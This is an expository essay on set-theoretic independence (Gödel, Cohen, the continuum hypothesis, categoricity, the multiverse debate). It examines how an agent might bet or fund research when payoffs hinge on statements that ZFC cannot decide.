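# How an AI should decide when outcomes hinge on mathematically independent statements

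## What an independent statement is and how a decision can hinge on one

An independent statement is a mathematical statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that Georg Cantor formulated in 1878. It is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics. Set theorists have found hundreds of examples across most branches of mathematics.

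Decision theory, the study of how an agent such as a person or an AI system should choose, mostly deals with uncertainty about the empirical world, which the agent can often reduce by observing it. If a payoff depends on an independent statement, the agent can search forever for a proof from its axioms and find none, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact to find. Mathematicians and philosophers have written far more about whether these statements are true than about how to act when a decision depends on one.

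### Axioms, proofs and models

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to recognise the axioms and check the steps. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof and, with unlimited time, list every theorem. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always proves at least one of them.

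Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system for the whole numbers. Its axioms govern adding one, addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. The much stronger system ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is about sets. Some of its axioms assert that certain sets exist, such as an empty set or an infinite one. Others form new sets from existing ones, such as the set of all subsets of a given set. The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets there is a set with exactly one member from each. Mathematicians can represent numbers, functions and spaces as sets, and almost all ordinary mathematics then follows from ZFC.

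A model of some axioms is a structure in which all of them hold. *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2020) gives group theory as an easy example, where a model of the axioms is just any group. A model of ZFC is a collection of objects with a relation that plays the part of "is a member of", such that every ZFC axiom is true. Anything the axioms prove holds in all their models. So if a statement S holds in one model and fails in another, the axioms neither prove nor refute it, and most independence proofs work this way.

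Independence is relative to the axioms. Curry Club Augsburg's *A primer to the set-theoretic multiverse philosophy* gives the example of a game in which a fighter chops heads off a hydra and a fixed rule determines how new heads grow. The number of heads usually grows rapidly, but ZFC proves that every way of playing kills the hydra after finitely many steps. PA proves that the fighter can win for each particular number of starting heads, but it cannot prove the general statement. The general statement is therefore independent for an agent that reasons only in PA, but not for one that reasons in ZFC.

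### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel announced his incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel's method produces a specific, fairly simple undecided sentence. It is a universal checkable sentence, which says that every whole number passes a test a computer can carry out. Adding this sentence as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system is also a formal system to which the theorem applies.

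The second theorem is that a consistent system T with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires cannot prove its own consistency. The statement that T is consistent, written Con(T), means that no proof from the axioms of T ends in a contradiction. Gödel showed how to code strings of symbols as numbers, which turns Con(T) into a claim about whole numbers. It is a universal checkable sentence, since a computer can check, for each number, whether it codes a proof of a contradiction. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC).

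Showing that ZFC cannot refute Con(ZFC) either requires a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency. Logicians call it 1-consistency, and it means that the system proves no false sentence of the form "some whole number passes this test". A refutation of Con(ZFC) would prove that some number codes a contradiction, which is false if ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is 1-consistent, Con(ZFC) is independent of it.

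ZFC plus the denial of Con(ZFC) is consistent if ZFC is, and so has models. These contain what Aaronson calls "nonstandard integers", extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Inside each model, one of these counts as the code for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, although it corresponds to no actual proof. What this system proves about arithmetic is a bad basis for bets, because the added axiom is false if ZFC is consistent, and the system proves everything if ZFC is inconsistent. An agent can therefore have consistent beliefs and still lose every bet it makes on them.

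### The continuum hypothesis

Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers. Set theorists write ℵ₀ (aleph-zero) for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, and ℵ₂ for the one after that. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is the claim that no size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers or, equivalently, that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

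In 1938 Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute CH. One can picture the sets as arising in stages, where each stage adds every subset of what is already there. At each stage, Gödel's construction adds only the subsets that a formula can define using the material of the previous stage. The result is the constructible universe, L. Gödel proved that all the axioms of ZFC hold in L and that, counted from inside, L has exactly ℵ₁ real numbers, which means CH holds there.

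Paul Cohen proved the other half in 1963 with a technique called forcing, which enlarges a model, whereas Gödel's method shrinks one. He started with a model that is countable when viewed from outside, and so lacks many sets of whole numbers, and added ℵ₂ of the missing sets. Badly chosen sets could make the axioms fail, because a single set can encode a lot of information. Cohen therefore used generic sets, which are built from finite approximations and have no property that the model can define and the construction can always avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* gives the example of containing only finitely many even numbers. Any finite approximation can be extended to include more even numbers, so a generic set contains infinitely many. The enlarged model still satisfies ZFC, but it now has at least ℵ₂ real numbers. If CH held in the starting model, its ℵ₁ original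 reals form a set of the intermediate size that CH forbids.

Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* states. An inconsistent ZFC would prove both CH and its negation. The natural response is to look for further axioms. One candidate, V = L, states that every set belongs to Gödel's constructible universe. It makes CH true, but most set theorists find it too restrictive. Large cardinal axioms assert the existence of infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove they exist. These axioms settle many questions that ZFC leaves open, but not CH.

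### Unproved, unprovable and indeterminate

People often run together three conditions that call for different behaviour from an agent.

A statement is unproved when nobody has yet found a proof or a refutation. This depends on what humans, and now machines, know, so it can change at any time. In the comments under *Incompleteness ex machina* (Aaronson, 2018), Aaronson remarked that nobody knew whether famous open problems such as P versus NP or the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, were undecidable in Gödel's sense. The Riemann hypothesis was merely unproved. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers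 check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

A statement is unprovable from given axioms when no proof exists. Ingenuity and computing power cannot change this, but changing the axioms can make the statement provable.

A statement lacks a determinate truth value when neither the facts nor the meanings of the words fix whether it is true. No theorem of Gödel or Cohen shows that any statement is like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions to the statements that ZFC leaves open. Sceptics hold that these statements have no definite answer and may be inherently vague. Gödel held that they have answers but that ZFC is too weak to settle them. His position fits the universe view, on which there is one intended universe of sets and every statement about it is true or false. Pluralists think several incompatible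 set theories are equally legitimate, or equally true of their own universes.

Three examples show that a statement can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The first, from Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty*, is that the googolth digit of pi is odd. A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros, so calculating the digit would take far too long in practice. But the calculation is finite, so PA already decides the statement, and hardly anyone doubts that the digit is either odd or even.

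Con(ZFC) is different, because no amount of computing would confirm it. A program that lists the theorems of ZFC would eventually find any contradiction, but if there is none, it would run forever. Most people who think about the question still regard the answer as fixed, because a contradiction either exists or doesn't. In a sense, independence even settles the answer. If a universal checkable sentence such as Con(ZFC) were false, some particular number would fail the test, and the calculation showing this would be a refutation. So any such sentence that ZFC cannot refute is true. This doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, because to know that ZFC cannot refute Con(ZFC), one must already believe that ZFC is consistent.

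CH is different because no calculation would exhibit a counterexample to it. Aaronson points out that there are two consistent ways to extend the axioms to settle Con(ZFC) but only one sound way, whereas models with CH and models without it are both at least somewhat plausible sketches of mathematical reality, and both have defenders. The disagreement about determinacy is therefore sharpest for CH, as is the puzzle about what an agent should do.

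### A bet on a mathematical statement

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act will lead to it. Under expected utility theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. One challenge it lists is imprecise probabilities, where the agent has no single number to use as a weight. This problem could clearly arise with independent statements.

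Now suppose an agent can either keep 40 units of utility or stake them on a mathematical statement S. If it stakes them, it receives 100 units if S is true and nothing if S is false. Let p be its credence in S. A second offer lets the agent keep or stake a separate 40 units, but this bet pays 100 if S is false and nothing if S is true.

| Choice | S is true | S is false | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
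| Keep 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stake 40 on S | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Stake 40 on the falsity of S (the twin) | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − p) |

Staking 40 units to receive 100 if S is true has positive expected value when p, the agent's credence in S, is above 0.4. The opposite bet, which pays 100 if S is false, has positive expected value when p is below 0.6. An agent with a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 should therefore accept both, and no credence justifies refusing both. Accepting both costs 80 units and returns 100 whether S is true or false, so an agent that refuses both because it has no idea about S forgoes a certain gain of 20. This reasoning assumes that S is true or false and that somebody pays out accordingly. If CH has no truth value, the terms of the bet don't specify what the agent receives.

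Standard probability theory does not permit a credence of 0.5 about the digit of pi, though that credence seems natural and makes both stakes worth 50. Bloom and Demski point out that the theory assumes logical omniscience, a perfect knowledge of what follows from what, and an agent with that knowledge would have credence 1 or 0. They call the ordinary condition of agents that lack this knowledge logical uncertainty.

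Neither CH nor its negation follows from ZFC, so an agent that is certain of ZFC and logically omniscient can have any credence in CH from 0 to 1 without breaking the laws of probability. Since that credence could fall on either side of the 0.4 threshold, the agent needs some further principle to decide whether to stake. The laws of probability are just as permissive about Con(ZFC), but there it is easier to say what a sensible agent would do, because one that trusts ZFC enough to plan with it presumably has a credence in its consistency far above 0.4.

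### How an outcome could hinge on S

A bookmaker cannot look up whether CH is true, which raises the question of how a payoff could depend on it. There are three candidate answers, but it is disputed whether any of them connects set theory to a real outcome.

One way a decision can hinge on a mathematical statement is through a physical process. For the digit of pi, a computer calculates the digit and releases the money. For Con(ZFC), a program searches for a contradiction and is wired to something the agent cares about. If ZFC is inconsistent, the program will eventually stop, but if ZFC is consistent, it will run forever and never reach a point at which a prize for consistency is due. The prize therefore has to be something like a disaster that never happens. Nobody has a comparable machine for CH, although Clarke-Doane (2025) argues in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic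 Metatheory* that some claims about determinism and regularity in idealised physical systems are true or false depending on whether we assume V = L or large cardinal axioms.

A decision can also hinge on an independent statement when the agent's goal refers to mathematical objects. For example, an AI system might be rewarded for each true conjecture it endorses on a list that includes Whitehead's problem in group theory or the Borel conjecture in measure theory, both of which are independent of ZFC. No physical event needs to depend on set theory, because the agent's utility refers to the sets directly. However, nobody can score the agent's performance without first taking a position on which conjectures are true.

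The remaining route is the choice of axioms for a model used in planning. Agents often plan with idealised models that contain continuous quantities and infinite sets of possibilities, and what such a model allows may depend on its axioms. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest case, a game from learning theory for two cooperating players. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob a few of them. Bob must then name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. If the points are whole numbers, Alice needs to send only the largest, and Bob names every number up to it. In general, the paper shows that Alice can manage with at most k points exactly when the set from which the points come is smaller than ℵₖ. Two points are therefore enough for real numbers exactly when CH holds.

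If CH is true, the real numbers can be ordered so that every non-empty set of them has a first member and each number has only countably many predecessors. The players agree in advance on such an order and on a list of each number's predecessors. Alice sends whichever of her points comes last in the order, along with whichever of her other points appears latest on that point's list. Bob names the last point and everything on its list up to and including the other point Alice sent. This set is finite and contains all of Alice's points. If CH is false, no strategy in which Alice sends only two points always succeeds.

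The game is a disguised learning problem. The learner sees random samples from an unknown distribution and must produce a finite set of real numbers that captures nearly as much of the probability as any finite set can. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a method for doing this exists if and only if the number of reals is below ℵ_ω, the first infinite size larger than every ℵₙ with n finite. CH implies that it is, but ZFC does not decide the question. They concede that the case may not arise in practical machine learning, and a later result supports this view. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) found another learning problem in which ZFC does not settle whether a method without randomness exists. But they also proved that ZFC gives an exact criterion for when such a method exists on every domain smaller than ℵ_ω.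 This includes every countable domain, such as the data that a computer can store in finite strings.

An example from finance is closer to a decision someone might face. *Nonconcave Robust Utility Maximization under Projective Determinacy* (Carassus and Ferhoune, 2024) considers an investor who is unsure which probabilities govern a market and wants the strategy with the best worst-case expected utility. The paper proves that an optimal strategy exists under fairly general conditions, using an axiom called Projective Determinacy, which states that one side always has a winning strategy in certain infinite two-player games. ZFC cannot prove this axiom, though it follows from large cardinal axioms. This is weaker evidence than the learning results that a decision can hinge on an independent statement, because the paper does not show that the investor would lack an optimal strategy without the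 axiom.

Whether a strategy can be proved to exist can also depend on strong axioms. Take a game with infinitely many players, each of whom sees the others' hats and must guess the colour of their own. ZFC proves that the players have strategies on which only finitely many of them guess wrong. *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game* (2025) explains that a system with only a weak form of the axiom of choice cannot prove that such strategies exist, and that nobody can construct one explicitly. A planner who moves from the weaker axioms to ZFC can therefore prove that a winning strategy exists but still cannot carry one out.

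## The view that a single universe of sets settles every question

The classic defence of the universe view is Gödel's 1964 essay on the continuum problem, reprinted in his *Collected Works Volume II* (1990). Gödel explained a set as anything obtainable from the whole numbers, or from other well-defined objects, by repeatedly applying the operation "set of". If this notion is sound, he argued, then set theory describes a "well-determined reality" in which the continuum hypothesis (CH) is either true or false. On this view, axioms that cannot decide CH describe that reality incompletely, and CH's independence from them is no evidence that it lacks a truth value.

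A common objection compares CH with Euclid's fifth postulate, the axiom about parallel lines. Once mathematicians knew that geometry was consistent with or without the postulate, they stopped asking whether it was true. Gödel replied that the question loses its meaning only if words such as "point" and "line" have no fixed meaning. If a line is the path of a light ray, the postulate is true or false, though it takes physics to find out which. He thought that "set" also has a definite meaning, so it still makes sense to ask whether CH is true after the independence proof.

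Gödel also pointed out that rival extensions of set theory, unlike rival geometries, can be unequal. One example is the axiom that there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the operations ZFC provides. Adding this axiom yields new theorems about whole numbers, whose individual instances a computer can check, whereas adding its negation yields none. This difference helps less with CH because, as Gödel conceded, even a generalised form of CH adds nothing to number theory.

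Koellner's *Truth in Mathematics* gives a clearer example of consistent rival systems that are not equally legitimate. If a universal checkable sentence, such as Con(ZFC), is independent of a consistent system, it must be true, so adding its negation yields a consistent system that proves something false. Independence alone therefore does not show that there is no fact of the matter. This removes one argument for pluralism about CH, but CH is not a universal checkable sentence and may still lack a truth value.

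Some mathematicians accept only part of Gödel's view. Mumford and Friedman (2026), in *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician*, hold that research mathematicians need to believe that every conjecture they work on has an answer. But set theorists disagree about how far the infinite sizes extend and which new axioms to accept, so Mumford and Friedman take the set of real numbers as given, but not arbitrary sets. Fixing the real numbers does not settle CH, because forcing can turn a model where CH fails into one where it holds without adding any real numbers. It does this by adding a new way of pairing the real numbers with other objects. Anyone who thinks CH has a truth value must also think it is determinate which sets of real numbers exist.

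### Dedekind, Zermelo and Kreisel

Categoricity theorems seem to prove that set-theoretic truth is determinate. Two models are isomorphic if their members can be paired off so that all the relations match, and the same sentences are true in isomorphic models. Axioms are categorical if all their models are isomorphic. Categorical axioms would therefore settle every question in their language, even if nobody could derive the answers.

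The usual versions of PA and ZFC are first-order theories and are not categorical. Their principles about properties, such as induction, apply only to properties that a formula of the language can express. Second-order versions apply these principles to every subset of the domain. Logicians call a model of a second-order theory full if its quantifiers over subsets range over all subsets of the domain.

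Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that the whole numbers have a categorical description. *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (Maddy and Väänänen, 2022) sets out his reasoning, which logicians now usually present as a theorem about second-order PA. The proof starts with two full models, each with a zero and an operation that adds one. It pairs the two zeros, and whenever two numbers are partners, it pairs the numbers that come right after them. By induction in the first model, each of its numbers gets a partner. The partners form a subset of the second model that contains zero and, for each number in it, the next one. Induction in the second model implies that any such subset is the whole model, so every number in the second model has a partner too. With first-order induction, the last step can fail and the second model can contain nonstandard integers, because there may be no formula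 that defines this subset.

Ernst Zermelo proved a similar theorem for sets in 1930. He showed that in every full model of second-order set theory the sets arise in stages, each with all the subsets of the one before. Martin (2018), in *Completeness or Incompleteness of Basic Mathematical Concepts*, gives the central step in a simple form. If two models match up to some stage, then all the members of any set in the first model's next stage already have partners in the second model. The second model contains every subset of its own stage, so it has a set of exactly those partners, and only one, because sets with the same members are identical. The two sets can therefore be paired. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that every set in the second model's next stage has a partner too.

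One can repeat this step, joining the pairings at limit stages, until one of the models runs out of stages. So one of any two full models is a copy of an initial part of the other. They can differ in height, but the same statements hold in both at every stage they share.

Georg Kreisel applied this to CH in the 1960s. Every set of real numbers has appeared two stages after the first infinite stage, along with codes for the pairings that compare the sizes of these sets. CH is therefore a claim about an early stage that all full models share. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct the rest of the argument. Kreisel counted a statement as mathematically definite if it or its negation holds in every full model of the second-order axioms. CH is either true or false at that shared stage, so it has the same truth value in every full model. Kreisel concluded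 that CH is definite, and he blamed our failure to decide it on our present analysis of the notion of set, not on the notion itself. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson drew a similar conclusion in 2011. *Non-mathematical Content by Mathematical Means* quotes his claim that, in a sense second-order logic makes precise, "there is only one set theory of the continuum".

Even if Kreisel was right, his argument gives an agent no way to find the answer. No computer program can list everything that holds in all full models of the second-order axioms, because it would also list every truth about the whole numbers, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

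Zermelo's theorem does not settle every question about sets either. A model that stops at the first inaccessible cardinal contains no inaccessible cardinals, while taller models contain at least one, so whether any exist depends on which full model is used. Settling that question too requires Gödel's stronger premise that there is a single universe with a definite height.

### What "all subsets" takes for granted

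The main objection to Kreisel concerns the step at which the second model "contains every subset". In 1976 Thomas Weston imagined two mathematicians who understand "all subsets" differently. Each can prove Zermelo's theorem using their own notion of set and conclude that all full models agree about CH. But CH might be true in every model the first mathematician calls full and false in every model the second calls full.

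*Non-mathematical Content by Mathematical Means* traces the problem to the background set theory used to prove the theorem. Full models give CH whatever truth value it has in that background. Someone who doubts that CH has a truth value will also doubt that it has one in the background, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

The paper considers two replies. A defender of Kreisel could treat the background as fundamental and deny that asking about alternative interpretations of it makes sense. But the defender could have said this about ordinary set theory from the start, without using second-order logic. Alternatively, the defender could apply Kreisel's argument to the background, to its own background, and so on, all at once. This would still allow two separate hierarchies of interpretations, with CH true throughout one and false throughout the other.

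Martin accepts that the concept of set is categorical, at least up to height, but he thinks it is an open question whether CH has a truth value. Categoricity means that CH would have the same truth value in every structure that fits the concept, but it doesn't show that any structure does. (Similarly, there can't be two different largest prime numbers, but the question of the largest prime's last digit has no answer, because there is no largest prime.) Martin contrasts his position with those of Gödel, who was sure that CH has a truth value, and the logician Solomon Feferman, who was sure that it doesn't. Martin thinks that if Feferman was right, the concept of set is defective in some way.

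Categoricity can turn a definite notion of "all subsets" into a truth value for CH, but it cannot supply the definite notion.

### Internal categoricity

Jouko Väänänen found a version of the argument that doesn't need full models. In *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse*, Meadows (2025) explains it with two people who both use ZFC but wonder whether they mean the same thing by "is a member of". Meadows gives each person a separate symbol for membership and combines their theories into one that contains every axiom twice, once for each symbol.

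Some ZFC axioms are templates with a slot for any formula. Under Replacement, for example, if a formula assigns an object to each member of a set, then those objects also form a set. In the combined theory, each person's templates can be filled with formulas containing either symbol. Väänänen proved that one can then define an isomorphism between the two notions of set. The two people must therefore agree about CH, even if neither can decide it. If one adds CH to their axioms and the other adds its negation, the combined theory is inconsistent.

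This argument can be stated without mentioning all subsets, but it requires each person to allow the other's vocabulary in their templates. The usual justification is that someone who accepts Replacement means it to hold for any assignment whatever, including those they cannot yet express. A pluralist can refuse to share vocabulary this way. Meadows also notes a possible worry that "any assignment whatever" brings back the second-order notion the argument was supposed to avoid.

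Meadows raises a further problem using MV, a theory that John Steel designed to accommodate the independence of CH. MV describes a generic multiverse, a collection of universes connected by forcing. W. Hugh Woodin had developed the idea of such a multiverse to argue against it. CH is true in some universes in the multiverse and false in others, and the language of MV cannot express CH as a claim about the multiverse as a whole. Meadows proved that MV is not internally categorical with its official axioms but is with a different choice of axioms for the same theory.

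Users of the second set of axioms can copy the argument from ZFC. They can show that any two of them who share a vocabulary are describing the same multiverse, and they could conclude that CH is indeterminate. Since CH cannot be both determinate and indeterminate, internal categoricity alone cannot establish either conclusion. The official axioms of MV fail the test, but that is no objection, because ZFC also has a set of axioms that fails it.

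A defender of the universe view can better reply that the second-order version of Replacement can justify sharing vocabulary in Replacement, while one of the templates in the alternative axioms for MV has an inconsistent second-order version. Meadows answers that facts about what one can define in MV justify sharing vocabulary there. Whether that is good enough is a philosophical question, so the universe view still rests on a judgement, rather than a theorem, that the notion of set is definite.

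### Treating independence as ignorance

None of these writers says how to bet on an independent statement S, but combining the universe view with expected utility theory gives a recommendation. If S is either true or false, an agent that cannot settle it from its axioms is ignorant of a fact. It should assign a credence to S and choose the act with the highest expected utility, as it would if it were unsure about the weather. How it could arrive at that credence is a separate problem.

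Learning that S is independent is not in itself a reason to move to a credence of 0.5. Someone who doubts CH for other reasons can go on doubting it after reading Cohen's proof. (Universal checkable sentences are the exception, since those that ZFC cannot refute are true.)

The earlier choice was between keeping 40 units and staking them for a return of 100 if S is true. A matching bet offers the same return for the same stake if S is false.

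| Credence in S | Keep 40 | Stake 40 on S | Stake 40 on the falsity of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

With a credence of 0.3, the agent should refuse the bet on S and accept the twin. With a credence of 0.6, it should accept the bet on S and be indifferent to the twin. The universe view also implies that exactly one of the two bets wins, which is why accepting both guarantees a gain of 20.

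The agent may be able to pay for research before it decides. Suppose that only the bet on S is available, that the agent's credence in S is 0.3, and that research would certainly reveal whether S is true. With probability 0.3, the agent learns that S is true and stakes its units for a return of 100. Otherwise it keeps its 40 units. The expected utility is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58, compared with 40 without research, so the agent should pay up to 18 units. With a credence of 0.6, the expected utility is 76 with research and 60 without, so research is worth up to 16 units.

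Research can be worth doing even if it gives only partial evidence, provided that it could change the decision. Suppose it is equally likely to move a credence of 0.3 up to 0.5 or down to 0.1. At 0.5, the agent would stake its 40 units for an expected 50, and at 0.1 it would keep them. The average is 45, so the research is worth 5 units. If the credence could move only to 0.35 or 0.25, the agent would keep its 40 units either way, and the research would be worth nothing for this decision.

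Knowing that S is independent also helps the agent choose which research to fund. Searching for a proof or refutation from ZFC would waste money, so the agent should fund the search for reasons to accept new axioms. Gödel thought that such reasons could come from a better understanding of the concept of set or from an axiom's success in simplifying proofs and unifying results. He expected new axioms to refute CH, but whether this kind of evidence can bear on CH is disputed.

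A bet on whether some digit of pi is odd looks similar, but calculating the digit is sure to end with the right answer. With a credence of 0.5, calculating it first raises the expected utility from 50 to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, so the calculation is worth up to 20 units. The agent can estimate in advance how much computation it will take, and a bookmaker can use the result to decide whom to pay. The agent can also test its credences by calculating many other digits and counting how often it was right.

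An agent that bets on CH has none of these assurances. It may spend money on research forever and still have a credence of 0.3. Suppose it thinks research has a one in ten chance of settling the question in time, whether CH is true or false, and that failure would leave its credence unchanged. The value of the research then falls from 18 units to 1.8. The universe view guarantees that the bet has a right answer, but people may never learn that answer, so the bet may never pay out.

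The calculations also assume that the agent is certain of the universe view. An agent that shares Martin's doubts must allow that S may have no truth value.

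## The view that there are many universes of sets

In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) argues that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe. The continuum hypothesis (CH) is true in some of these universes and false in others, and he thinks that anyone who knows how it behaves across them already has the answer to the continuum problem. Pluralists therefore reject the universe view's claim that an agent betting on CH is guessing at a hidden fact.

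### Hamkins's multiverse

Gödel believed that sets exist independently of us and that there is only one universe of them. Hamkins agrees that sets exist independently of us but believes there are many universes of them. *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (Hamkins, 2012) compares these universes to shades of blue, which are all real colours even if people argue about which one deserves the name.

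Hamkins's main evidence is what set theorists have done since Cohen. They build models with almost any combination of features they like and move easily between them. A believer in a single universe has to say that many of these worlds are imaginary or are simulations inside the real one. Hamkins thinks it makes more sense to say that they exist.

The disagreement is sharpest over forcing, which enlarges a model by adding sets from outside it. On the universe view, no sets lie outside the universe, so the universe has no forcing extensions. Hamkins replies that the real numbers contain no square root of −1 either. Mathematicians calculated with such roots long before they accepted them, and eventually learned to represent complex numbers as pairs of real numbers. Set theorists can likewise work out, from inside a universe, what would be true in its forcing extensions, and a theorem guarantees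 that they can safely reason as if those extensions existed.

Hamkins admits that a defender of the universe view can also use this theorem, to explain why the extensions merely seem to exist. He also admits that set theory cannot prove that they do exist. He claims only that pluralism makes better sense of mathematical experience, not that the universe view is incoherent. He rejects the categoricity arguments because he sees no reason to think there is only one background concept of set in which to carry them out.

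Forcing can extend any universe to one where CH holds and to another where it fails, so Hamkins calls CH a light switch. These changes can be made while preserving large cardinals, so large cardinal axioms don't settle CH. For Hamkins, the answer to the continuum problem is what set theorists now know in detail about how to make CH true or false and what else can hold alongside it. But an agent that has staked 40 units on CH could know all of this and still not know whether it has won.

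Other pluralists accept fewer universes than Hamkins. The survey *More than a Decade in the Set-Theoretic Multiverse* (2025) places Hamkins at one extreme and, at the other, the set-generic multiverse, in which every universe comes from a single core universe. Steel's generic multiverse is also narrower than Hamkins's. Maddy and Meadows (2020), in *A Reconstruction of Steel's Multiverse Project*, examine the defect Steel suspects in CH and what it would take to remove it. The survey describes Hamkins's universes as "on a par". Hamkins is more guarded, writing that "there is no obligation to consider them all as somehow equal".

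The most radical form of the view may undermine itself. Barton and Waxman, in *Is the radical multiverse view coherent?*, read Hamkins as committed to the principle that only what all models of ZFC agree on is determinate. But the notion of a model of ZFC is not determinate by this standard, so the principle has no fixed meaning. They describe two ways out. A pluralist can give up the principle and accept that the whole numbers are determinate, which Hamkins doubts. Or the pluralist can consider only fragments of ZFC small enough to be "feasible", but then the view no longer fits closely with what set theorists do. Anyone interested mainly in CH loses much less with the first option, because it leaves pluralism about CH intact.

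### Why Hamkins expects no new axiom to settle CH

Many set theorists hope for what Hamkins calls a dream solution, in which someone proposes a new principle that everyone finds obviously true of sets, then proves that it implies CH or its negation. Hamkins argues that such a proof would now make set theorists stop finding the principle obvious. They have spent decades working in universes where CH holds and universes where it fails, and have found nothing wrong with either kind, but the principle would rule one kind out. He compares their position to that of someone who has been to Manhattan and hears a principle implying that only Brooklyn exists.

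His main example is an argument against CH that Chris Freiling published in 1986. Freiling considers functions f that assign a countable set of real numbers, f(x), to every real number x. Freiling's axiom of symmetry states that for every such function, there are two numbers x and y such that y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y). This seems plausible if we imagine throwing two darts at the real line. The first lands on x. Since f(x) is countable, it is a negligible part of the line, so the second dart will almost certainly land on some y outside it. The order of the throws shouldn't matter, so x will almost certainly lie outside f(y) too.

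But the axiom contradicts CH. If CH is true, the real numbers have an ordering in which each has only countably many predecessors, like the one Alice and Bob used in the learning game. Let f(x) be the countable set containing x and all its predecessors. Of any two numbers, one comes earlier and so belongs to the other's set, contradicting the axiom. The converse also holds, so Freiling's axiom is equivalent to the negation of CH.

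Few people accepted this as a refutation of CH. Critics said the dart argument assumes one can sensibly measure the set of pairs (x, y) in which y belongs to f(x). Freiling had already answered this objection, saying that his intuition about darts was more basic than the mathematical theory of measure and had helped to justify that theory. Hamkins is more interested in where the objection came from than in who was right. Mathematicians knew of sets in the plane that look negligible from one direction and enormous from another, so they no longer trusted simple intuitions about darts.

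Another example is the principle that a larger set always has more subsets. Hamkins reports that many mathematicians find this obvious. Set theorists almost never accept it as an axiom, because they know many models where it fails. In Cohen's original model where CH is false, a set of size ℵ₁ is larger than the set of whole numbers but has the same number of subsets.

These examples support a prediction about which axioms set theorists will accept, but they are weaker evidence that CH lacks a single truth value. Someone who believes in one universe can reply that set theorists can work in a model that doesn't contain all the sets, as they do with Cohen's countable models. Hamkins wants an explanation of how experience in the rejected worlds could be an illusion, and he makes the same demand of Woodin's more technical arguments about CH. *The Landscape of Large Cardinals* (2022), a survey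 that discusses Woodin's programme, suggests that it could aim more modestly to describe an especially elegant universe. Hamkins could accept that aim, since he allows people to prefer some universes to others.

Hamkins also gives a reason to be wary of relying on set theorists' experience. In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, Hamkins (2024) imagines that Newton and Leibniz had explained more clearly that infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus, belong to a second number system. This system extends the real numbers, obeys the same laws and fills every gap between numbers. Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that one can build calculus this way. In the imagined history, mathematicians would have wanted to prove that the description fits only one structure, as Dedekind did for the whole numbers. CH makes such a proof possible for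 a system the size of the real numbers, so they might have come to see CH as an axiom that calculus needs. If this is right, the feeling that both answers to CH are legitimate depends partly on the order in which people made their discoveries, which makes it a less reliable guide to which universes exist.

### Koellner's layers

Koellner asks what it would take to establish pluralism, and his answer differs between layers of mathematics. He thinks there is no convincing case for pluralism about the whole numbers. ZFC leaves open many statements in the next layer up, which concerns sets of whole numbers, but he argues that there are good theoretical reasons to prefer some answers to others, much as there are in physics.

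His chief example is a broader form of Projective Determinacy, the axiom that guarantees the uncertain investor an optimal strategy. One of its plausible consequences is that nobody can cut a ball into pieces that are definable in a certain sense and reassemble them paradoxically. Woodin proved that a group of these consequences implies the axiom, so any rival axiom with the same consequences must also imply it. Large cardinal axioms imply it too, as do strong theories that contradict one another on other matters. And if there are enough large cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth of any statement at this layer.

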